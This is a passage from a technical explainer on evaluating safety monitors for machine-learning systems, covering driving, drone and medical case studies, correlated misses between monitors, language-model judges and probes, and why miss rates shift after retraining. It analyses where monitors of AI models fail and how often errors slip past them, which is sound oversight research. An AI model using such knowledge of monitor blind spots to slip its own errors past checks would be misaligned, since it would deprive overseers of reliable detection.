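One remedy is to score errors by size instead of marking each output right or wrong. In medical image segmentation, for example, models outline structures such as organs in scans, and an outline can be partly wrong. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of four outlines with errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, correctly ranked from most to least confident. Swapping the first two is worse than swapping the last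 two, because it makes a poor outline look like the most reliable one. A rank correlation falls by the same amount either way, but AURC calculated from the error sizes rises from 0.335 to 0.435 after the first swap and only to 0.336 after the second.

Grading errors still leaves out what the vehicle or device does after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare the behaviour of the whole system with and without the monitor. They use a safety return *S*, which scores how safe the system is after an output, and a mission return *M*, which scores how much of its job it gets done. Averaged over the test inputs,

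- **safety gain** = *S* with the monitor − *S* without it
- **residual hazard** = *S* with a perfect model − *S* with the monitor
- **availability cost** = *M* without the monitor − *M* with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the model would cause without a monitor.

In the simplest case, *S* is 0 for a missed error and 1 for anything else, while *M* is 0 for a false alarm and 1 for anything else. Each of the three measures is then a count divided by the number of outputs. In the constructed example, the 300 caught errors give a safety gain of 0.03, the 200 missed errors a residual hazard of 0.02, and the 950 false alarms an availability cost of 0.095. Dividing the safety gain and the residual hazard by the model's error rate gives the detection rate and the miss rate, and dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false-alarm rate. AUGRC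 averages this residual hazard over all acceptance rates.

### Three tests

Guerin and colleagues tried these measures on image classification, emergency braking and drone landing, scoring each in two ways. They did not calculate an availability cost for the drone because its only goal was a safe emergency landing. The main results were:

| Test | What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
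|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, autoencoder monitor | Model errors | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Photographs, classifier monitor | Model errors | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| Braking | Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Braking | Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Dangerous candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone | Danger of the final landing zone | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

In the first test, a network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, some with altered brightness, while two monitors looked for unusual features. One monitor took the features from the classifier itself, and the other took them from an autoencoder, a separate network trained to reproduce images. The autoencoder monitor missed 43% of the classifier's errors, compared with 77% for the classifier monitor, but it raised twice as many false alarms. The classifier monitor did no better than random rejection,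 since it rejected 22.8% of the outputs and caught 22.8% of the errors.

Guerin and colleagues then scored the monitors on whether they flagged the altered images. The scores changed considerably, and the autoencoder monitor had a much higher safety gain than the other monitor. This second method ignores whether the classifier was right, so the autoencoder monitor would get the same score whichever classifier it protected.

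In the braking test, a simulated car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare in the camera image. The monitor checked for low contrast and for objects that appeared implausibly, and any alarm stopped the car at once. Counted frame by frame, the monitor missed about 24% of the detector's errors and raised false alarms on about 9% of correct frames.

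The monitor looks much worse when measured by accidents. Without it, eight runs (about 15%) would have ended in an accident, and it prevented only four of those. It also cut the car's driving time by 80 percentage points. A single alarm ended a run, so a false alarm near the start meant losing all the remaining frames. A car that could keep driving after a false alarm would lose less time.

The random-rejection test works here too. Leaving the car parked in a randomly chosen 80% of the runs would lose no more driving time than the monitor does and would prevent 80% of the accidents on average, compared with the monitor's 50%. Eight accidents are too few to prove that the monitor is worse than chance, but they provide no evidence that it is better.

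The drone test concerned an emergency landing in a city. A model labelled each part of an aerial image as road, building, tree and so on, and proposed landing zones free of roads and buildings. The monitor examined each zone at higher resolution and rejected any where it found a forbidden area. If no zone passed, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The researchers used 420 images, including versions with fog, blur and other disturbances.

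Among the proposed landing zones, the monitor caught 80.5% of the dangerous ones and missed 19.5%, which gives a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When the researchers scored the place where the drone would actually land, the safety gain dropped to 0.108 and the residual hazard rose slightly to 0.212. The two residual hazards aren't directly comparable, because the gain and hazard add up to 1 by the first method and only 0.32 by the second. By the second method, about 66% of the original hazard remained (0.212 out of 0.32).

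### Why the two methods disagree

Only some errors lead to harm. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement may continue safely, but failing to detect one in the road can be fatal. A monitor could catch most of a detector's errors and still miss most of those that cause accidents. Salvi and colleagues adopted the same three measures for their driving monitor because accuracy and similar measures treat every perception error as equally hazardous.

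The timing of alarms also matters. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian for 100 frames, and the car can no longer stop after the tenth. A monitor that raises its first alarm at frame 11 can catch 90% of the faulty frames, but its warning comes too late for the car to stop. *EvoEye* (2026), on a monitor for self-driving cars, therefore counts a dangerous run as detected only if the monitor gives a set number of consecutive warnings before the collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar problem with mission rules. A monitor that used only the vehicle's current state detected some broken rules, but often intervened when the mission was already much harder to complete.

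A false alarm can cause harm. If the drone's monitor rejects a safe landing zone, the next choice may be worse, and opening the parachute may bring the drone down on a road. In some images the monitor made the landing more dangerous, so its safety gain was negative. AURC and AUGRC don't measure this harm because they treat a rejected output as harmless.

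## Do several monitors together miss fewer errors?

If a single alarm is enough to stop an output, adding a monitor can lower the miss rate but not raise it. The rate falls less when the monitors miss many of the same errors, and each new monitor adds its own false alarms. Even a single monitor can have a similar problem, because the inputs that lead the model to make errors may also lead the monitor to miss them.

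### Why the rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of inputs and a checker's supplier reports that the checker misses 15% of errors. If the checker misses 15% of this particular model's errors, multiplying the two gives the correct rate of undetected errors, 0.75% of inputs. That figure can be badly wrong if the supplier measured the 15% separately, for instance by planting one error in each of many typical inputs and counting how many the checker missed.

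The trouble is that real errors are not spread evenly. Suppose 90% of the inputs are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Checker's miss rate | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Undetected errors | 0.1% | 24.6% | 2.55% |

Undetected errors occur on 2.55% of inputs, more than three times the predicted 0.75%. The checker misses 51% of the model's errors (2.55 out of 5), rather than the supplier's 15%. The supplier's figure gives hard inputs a weight of 10%, their share of all inputs, but they produce 82% of the errors.

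Popov and Strigini express this as a general formula:

undetected errors = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from input to input. It is the average, over all inputs, of the error rate's difference from its average multiplied by the miss rate's difference from its average. Here it is 1.8 percentage points, the gap between 0.75% and 2.55%.

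Engineers first met this problem with N-version software. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) note in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that experiments showed separately developed programs could not be assumed to fail independently. This is because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

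The covariance can also be negative. A checker built for the hard inputs might miss 6% of errors on those inputs and 16% on easy ones. It still misses 15% on average, but undetected errors fall to 0.39%. Popov and Strigini stress that nobody knows the sign in advance, so the simple product is neither a safe upper limit nor a safe lower limit.

They also warn about a common testing method, in which engineers divide the inputs into groups, measure the detection rate in each, and weight the results by how common each group is. In the example, this gives the misleading 15%. Weighting each group by its share of the model's errors gives the correct 51%, but engineers can do that only if they know where this model fails.

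### Combining alarms

How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 40% of errors and raise a false alarm on 10% of correct outputs, and an alarm from either one stops the output. Then 16% of errors pass both monitors if their misses are independent, but 40% pass if they miss exactly the same errors. If their false alarms are independent, the second monitor also raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 19%.

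A fair comparison for a pair of monitors is a single monitor with a lower alarm threshold. With the bell-shaped score curves used earlier, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate misses 41% of errors. Lowering its threshold until the false-alarm rate is 19% reduces the share of missed errors to 27%. A second monitor of the same quality is therefore worth adding only if it catches more than about a third of the errors the first misses.

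Engineers can instead stop an output only when several monitors raise an alarm. This reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. If every monitor has to raise an alarm, the combination misses at least as many errors as the monitor that misses the most.

### Five models checking a brain scan

The five models that Fang and colleagues used to check the brain-bleed product had different architectures, but all five agreed with it on 23% of its errors (138 of 592). If each had independently repeated half of the product's errors, all five would have agreed on only about 3% of them. Independent models would reach 23% only if each repeated about three quarters of the product's errors.

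Fang and colleagues examined the shared errors and found that most involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. The study's accuracy figures match its counts only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's output. If so, the product and all five models missed a bleed in 117 of the 138 shared errors.

Error detection improved as the researchers increased the number of models from one to five. One measure levelled off after four models, while another was still improving at five. More training data also helped, up to about 10,000 scans.

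The 23% figure applies when any dissent triggers an alarm. In the procedure that Fang and colleagues propose, a "no bleeding" verdict gets a warning only if all five models disagree with it, so more errors would pass without a warning. Even this strict rule may not be worth using where bleeds are rare. When 5% of patients had bleeds, warnings on "no bleeding" verdicts improved accuracy by a relative 0.41%, while 1.4% of cases were false alarms.

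These counts come from a May 2025 preprint of a study that *npj Digital Medicine* published that October. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports similar gains and false-alarm rates from the published version. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that the scans on which the monitor fails are typically difficult for radiologists too. The person who reads a scan that the monitor did not flag may therefore miss the same subtle bleed.

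### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues combined three monitors that use different kinds of evidence, which should reduce the overlap in the errors they miss. They tested the monitors on 2,212 images of runways, and any of the three could reject an image. The rates below are converted from the paper's tables, which give shares of all images. The third column is the product of the individual miss rates, which would be the combined miss rate if the misses were unrelated.

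| Monitors | Miss rate | If misses were unrelated | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 77% | – | 20% |
| Inputs | 80% | – | 19% |
| Internal values | 80% | – | 8% |
| Conditions and inputs | 63% | 62% | 34% |
| Conditions and internal values | 63% | 62% | 25% |
| Inputs and internal values | 65% | 64% | 25% |
| All three | 52% | 49% | 39% |

The measured miss rates are close to those expected if the monitors' misses were unrelated, so the main problem was that each monitor missed too many errors, not that they missed the same ones. Dario and colleagues say that the combined gains nearly match the sum of the individual gains, and conclude that the monitors are complementary. But three monitors that rejected images at random would also miss different errors, and the earlier comparison showed that the real monitors did only a little better than random rejection.

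When the input monitor was added to the conditions monitor, about a fifth of the additional images it rejected were errors. That is no better than chance, because the model errs on a fifth of all images. When the monitor of internal values was added to the other two, about two fifths of its additional rejections were errors. An engineer who could use only two monitors would do better to pair the conditions monitor with the monitor of internal values. That pair misses the same share of errors as the conditions and input monitors together, with fewer false alarms.

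The input monitor missed no errors in six of the fifteen tests on artificially degraded images, but in each of the six it rejected at least 99.8% of the images. Those six tests used all three levels of noise, the two stronger levels of ordinary blur and the strongest brightening. With light noise, the model was still right on 68% of the images, so most of the rejections in that test were false alarms.

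Adding the monitor of internal values to the input monitor helped most where the input monitor rejected fewer images. In light fog, it cut the miss rate from 63% to 52%. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it cut the miss rate from 85% to 71%. But in that case the pair rejected 33% of the images and caught 29% of the errors, which is worse than rejecting the same share of images at random.

Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for degraded images because they are rare in practice. That is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to find the runway. They concede that the monitors also reject too many ordinary images for use in a safety-critical system.

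### Language models that make the same mistakes

A simple way to monitor a language model is to ask another model the same question and raise an alarm if the answers differ. This monitor misses an error whenever both models give the same wrong answer.

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a harder set with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models chose the same wrong option more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they had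 different makers and designs.

The monitor's miss rate is lower than 60%, because the second model often answers correctly when the first is wrong. If the second model is wrong on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the monitor misses 30% of the errors.

Models' errors may overlap more in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

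Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, a standard formula gives

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

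The nine judges on this panel are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

Kohli's counts also show how such a panel would perform as a monitor if the other eight models checked GPT-4o. GPT-4o was wrong on 354 of 1,000 items, and all nine models gave the same wrong answer on 29. An alarm at any disagreement would therefore miss only 8% of GPT-4o's errors. But it would also go off on 55% of GPT-4o's correct answers, because all nine models were right on only 290 items. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for independent judges.

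Kohli chose items on which people often disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But the task alone doesn't explain the overlap in their errors, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Correlations between pairs of monitors can also hide how often a larger group fails together. Suppose a model makes four equally common kinds of error, and three monitors, A, B and C, miss the following:

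| Kind of error | Missed in system X by | Missed in system Y by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | A, B and C | A and B |
| Wrong name | A | A and C |
| Wrong place | B | B and C |
| Wrong number | C | nobody |

Systems X and Y each have three monitors. In both systems, each monitor misses half of the errors, and a quarter of the errors get past both monitors in any pair. A quarter of the errors get past all three monitors in system X but none do in system Y, so an engineer who measured only pairs could not distinguish the systems.

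Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Chen's 5.2% figure limits how many errors a group of models can correct, but not how many it can detect. If all 67 models are wrong but give different answers, no vote among them can find the right one, but their disagreement still shows that some of them are wrong. Such disagreement is more likely on open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, than on multiple-choice questions or yes-or-no verdicts.

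### Choosing a second model

Engineers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a checker from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept shares *p* and *q* of the false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

share accepted by both = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

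The covariance result also applies to two yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a model and its checker each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their verdicts on those claims is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims, so the checker misses 49% of the model's errors rather than the 20% expected from its own error rate. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts only 15% of false claims has almost the same effect.

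Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not consistently reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. With one way of reading verdicts from the models' activations, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

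Accuracy is therefore a better guide to choosing a checker than the maker's name. A more accurate checker makes fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results indicate that a larger share of them may coincide with the model's. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the specific model and checker they use fail together.

Even adding a different kind of monitor may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models made nearly all of the confident errors that one decision model made, so using the two in sequence gained little.

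A second model can still help detect errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared two ways to predict whether a model's answer is correct, using either a second model's agreement or the semantic entropy of ten samples from the original model. In 13 pairings on a multiple-choice exam, agreement had an AUROC of 0.61–0.84, compared with 0.52–0.74 for semantic entropy, and was better in every pairing. However, the checker was always at least five percentage points more accurate than the model it checked, so an engineer could often have used the checker to answer the questions instead. Drawing more samples from one model is a weaker safeguard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) drew 50 answers per question and found that agreement among them predicted correctness only weakly, and worst for the most consistent of the leading models.

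Engineers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true one too. The test shows that they share errors on at least 6 pairs. It misses the other 4, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

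### A checker that might be perfect

Multiplication is sound in one case. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults, so it was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor.

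A system as simple as the secondary one might have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby therefore don't ask how often it fails. They ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The reactor is in danger only if the primary system fails and the secondary system is imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary one does.
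3. Whether the secondary system is imperfect is a fact about its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. A failure of the primary system on a particular demand therefore doesn't make imperfection any more likely.
4. The chance of a joint failure is at most the primary system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the secondary system is imperfect.

If the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands and the secondary system has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one failure in 100,000 demands. The bound has no covariance term because the probability of imperfection is the same for every input.

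There is a 99% chance that the secondary system never fails and a 1% chance that it fails on some demands, possibly on every one that matters. The 1% is therefore not a miss rate, and in the worst case the plant is no safer than with the primary system alone.

In practice nobody knows either probability exactly, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If the primary system fails a test because its engineers misunderstood a requirement, the secondary system may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a separate probability *C* for faults common to both systems, so the bound becomes approximately

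*C* + failure rate × probability of imperfection

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for *C*. In the example, this doubles the bound to two in 100,000, and improving either system alone could not bring it below one in 100,000.

The claim that a checker is perfect covers only critical failures, but it rules them out however long the system runs. A proof that the checker meets its specification supports the claim but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in testing disproves the claim, and the engineers must then replace the checker.

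Most output monitors for machine learning cannot meet this standard. A confidence threshold that is known to miss errors is certain to be imperfect, so the bound is the model's own error rate. The same is true of the road-sign rule that cannot tell a 30 sign misread as 50 from a real 50 sign.

The argument can work for a narrower kind of failure. Suppose a learned controller sets insulin doses, and a short program blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers could plausibly claim that this program never lets a larger dose through. They could then multiply the rate at which the controller orders such doses by the probability that the program is imperfect, and add *C*. The result would cover doses above the maximum, but not lower doses that are still wrong for the patient.

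Such a rule is harder to find for perception, because no short program can establish from an image that the road is clear. A checker that uses the same camera as the model also shares the camera's faults. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering out spikes in sensor data. That software had no independently designed backup, and they warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are duplicated.

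## Does a measured miss rate hold when the monitored model changes?

A measured miss rate may not hold when the monitored model changes. The rate is an average over the errors that one model makes. Retraining changes those errors, so the miss rate can change even if the monitor stays the same.

Suppose a model makes obvious errors, of which the monitor detects 90%, and subtle errors, of which it detects 30%. Engineers then retrain the model:

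| Per 1,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 8 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 2 | 3.5 |
| All errors | 10 | 5.5 |
| Detected errors | 7.8 | 2.85 |
| Undetected errors | 2.2 | 2.65 |
| Detection rate | 78% | 52% |

The new model makes 45% fewer errors, but 20% more errors reach the user. Multiplying the new error rate by the old miss rate of 22% gives an estimate of 1.2 undetected errors per thousand outputs, less than half the true figure. Retraining changes how often the model errs on each input, so it can change the covariance in the formula as well as the average error rate.

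Undetected errors can rise only if some kind of error becomes more frequent. If the model makes errors of kind *k* at a rate *e*ₖ and the monitor misses a share *m*ₖ of them, then

undetected errors = *e*₁*m*₁ + *e*₂*m*₂ + …

As long as each *m*ₖ stays the same, the sum can grow only if at least one *e*ₖ does. In the example, subtle errors rose from 2 to 3.5. Had they stayed at 2, undetected errors would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.6, even though the miss rate would have risen from 22% to 40%. A higher miss rate after an update therefore doesn't always leave users worse off. In the extreme case, engineers correct exactly the errors that the monitor flags. The miss rate is then 100%, because the monitor misses all 2.2 remaining errors, but users face no more errors than before.

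Assuming a constant miss rate *m*ₖ is reasonable for a monitor that uses only inputs and outputs, provided the kinds of error are narrow enough. The assumption is doubtful for a monitor that uses the model's confidence or internal values, because retraining changes those too. The retrained model may repeat an old mistake with more confidence, and a threshold that used to catch it will then miss it.

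### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Safety engineers would like to measure a monitor's detection rate once and reuse it for each new version of a car. They could then estimate the new version's accident rate by multiplying its error rate by the monitor's miss rate, which takes much less testing than counting accidents directly. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated car to show how this estimate can go wrong.

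A single neural network drove the car through a city, and the researchers saved copies of it at five stages of training. The monitor contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It used LiDAR to track objects ahead, estimated how fast the car was approaching them, and braked if the remaining distance was too short. The researchers combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations, which gave 2,400 scenarios. They tested each version of the network in two steps:

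1. The car drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and the researchers recorded every action.
2. They replayed the same actions with the monitor running. In the last two seconds before a recorded crash, an alarm made the car brake. Earlier alarms counted as false and had no effect.

The replay ensured that the monitor faced exactly the same hazards. If early false alarms had slowed the car, it might never have met the hazard that caused the original crash. The detection rate here is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so a detection required both the alarm and the braking to work.

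The second and fifth versions of the network compare as follows:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

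The fifth version crashed less often than the second at every traffic level without the monitor, but more often at every level with it. The gap with the monitor was largest with twice the vehicles, where the fifth version crashed 0.204 times per km and the second crashed 0.1725 times. That is 18% more, although the fifth version crashed 26% less without the monitor. In default traffic, the gap with the monitor was only 4%, which could easily be chance.

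Averaged over the four levels, the monitored crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. Someone who assumed the detection rate had not changed would have calculated 0.107, 39% too low, and reported that the car had become safer.

Further training did not always have this effect. Between the first and second versions, the crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per km in default traffic, while the detection rate stayed at 0.76. The monitored car was also safer with the fifth version than with the first at every traffic level. Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type, so it is unclear which hazards became more common between the second and fifth versions.

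They present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. Their car was immature, and without the monitor even its best version crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in default traffic. The setup also made it impossible for the monitor to cause a crash, for instance by braking so hard that another vehicle hits the car from behind. A real controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking.

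Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alarms would reduce the detection rate further. That seems likely, because such training would mainly remove errors that the monitor already catches. As the constructed example shows, a drop in the detection rate for this reason alone would do no harm. The training would be dangerous if it also made the errors that the monitor misses more frequent.

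### Are stronger language models' errors harder to catch?

With language models, researchers can keep the checker fixed and change the model whose answers it judges. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 models. Each model answered questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged every model's answers without being shown the correct answers.

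Stronger models tend to fail on harder questions, and that alone could make their errors harder to spot. To remove this effect, the researchers sampled 64 answers per question from each model and measured detection only on questions that every model got wrong at least once. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subjects. The trend also held for two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict.

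Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to surface errors. Weak models more often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop without giving an answer. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then build a coherent solution on that mistake, which leaves the judge fewer obvious errors to detect.

A stronger model makes fewer errors, so a higher miss rate does not necessarily mean that more errors reach the user. At miss rates of 32% for the weaker model and 83% for the stronger one, the stronger model would have to make at least 61% fewer errors to leave no more of them undetected. Checking can also remove much of a stronger model's advantage in accuracy. In the same study, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, but only 2.5 points more accurate among the answers accepted by the checker,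 GPT-4o.

Using a stronger judge may not help much either. GPT-4o's advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models they judged became stronger. Both judges are old, but newer ones show some of the same pattern. In the mathematics test by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged solutions by all three models. All three found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, which was the weakest at solving the problems. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the most errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though GPT-5 solved more problems completely than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A model's overall accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to detect.

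Pandit and colleagues also found that one checker scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark but only 37.3 on theirs. The new benchmark uses both harder problems and stronger models, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop comes from the models.

Kim and colleagues found that accurate models' mistakes overlap, which may be another reason for the trend. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern and also shows that judges favour models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy.

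Rule-based monitors can also have different miss rates for models of similar strength. The software tests that Yu and colleagues examined were the same for every coding agent. If their strengthened tests are right about which patches are wrong, the original tests had these miss rates for four of the leading agents:

| Agent | Passed original tests | Passed strengthened tests | Miss rate of original tests |
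|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 35% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 36% |

Here the agent with the fewest errors also had the lowest miss rate, so fewer errors need not mean a higher miss rate. TRAE came first under the original tests partly because so many of its errors passed them. An engineer who chooses between models by how often a monitor accepts their outputs can likewise overrate a model whose errors the monitor often misses. With 500 problems per agent, chance may explain part of the differences.

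### When the checker has not seen the model before

A learned checker may do worse on a new model because its training data came from older ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges that had to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. They trained nine judges on answers by four older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and tested them on answers by five stronger models, which solved 42–50%. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Training the judges on those answers instead raised the accuracy of all nine, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

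Subtler errors cannot fully explain these losses, because eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers did worse on the older models' answers than on the stronger models' answers. This suggests that familiarity with a model's style matters too. These figures come from choices between two answers, so they can't be converted into miss rates for a monitor that checks one answer at a time.

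Other studies found that an unfamiliar model made little difference. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and tested each probe on text from the other four. The AUROC was usually 0.02–0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. Even so, if the scores follow two normal curves, a drop from 0.90 to 0.87 raises the miss rate from 30% to 38% at a 10% false-alarm rate. All the probes also did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller model does not know, which would cause false alarms more than misses.

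*Grounding Probes* reports that leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered the probe's AUROC by at most about 0.02. But the probe was less effective on the most accurate models, even when their answers were in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for GPT-3.5, which made unsupported statements in about 10% of their answers, and 0.84–0.92 for the other four models, which made them in 38–56%. GPT-4's figure is uncertain because it produced only 42 faulty answers in the test, and all six models date from 2023. Still, the results suggest that a monitor can work almost as well on an unfamiliar model but be less effective on a stronger one.

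*HalluPeer* reports the most stable result. Its detectors were trained on false statements that one language model had planted in peer reviews. When two other models planted the statements, the detectors' F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, changed by only 0.01–0.02 on average in the main task. All three models followed the same list of error types and the same procedure, so the mix of errors changed little, and the miss rate should change little as a result. A real model's mix of errors is not fixed in this way and may change as the model improves.

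### Testing again after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the model and the monitor together after every change to the model. A fair test compares the old model and its monitor with the new model and its monitor, using undetected errors per thousand outputs or accidents per kilometre. Looking only at the model's error rate would have made the fifth version of the simulated car seem preferable, and looking only at the miss rate can make a harmless update look bad.

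If undetected errors have risen, sorting them by kind shows which kinds to investigate. The most worrying are those that have become more frequent and that the monitor often misses. A kind of error that the old model never made has no measured miss rate, so the cautious assumption is that the monitor catches none of it.

The amount of work a new test takes depends on the kind of output. For a classifier, engineers can reuse a labelled test set if they have kept it out of the retraining, because the correct label for a photograph of a 30 sign doesn't change when the model does. A language model will word many answers differently after an update, so somebody has to judge the new ones, which can be slow if they are mathematical proofs. With a vehicle, engineers have to run whole trips again, because one changed action alters what the car meets afterwards.

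Some monitors need adjusting before they are tested on a new model. A probe that reads the monitored model's activations must be retrained when that model changes. A probe that reads a separate model's activations, as in *Grounding Probes*, does not need retraining, but it may still need a new threshold if the new monitored model makes errors more or less often.

Engineers can also update a learned checker along with the model. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on newer answers did about as well on older answers as the judges they replaced, so one judge could serve both versions during a changeover. They recommend testing each judge separately because the effect of new models varied between judges without a clear pattern. Updating the checker also changes the miss rate for each kind of error, so measurements from the old model and checker no longer apply. If the new model is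 more accurate, each test will contain fewer errors, so engineers will need more outputs to measure the miss rate as precisely as before.

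## How much data does it take to establish a miss rate?

The precision of a measured miss rate depends on how many wrong outputs the test contains. Correct outputs add nothing to the estimate, because the miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor fails to flag.

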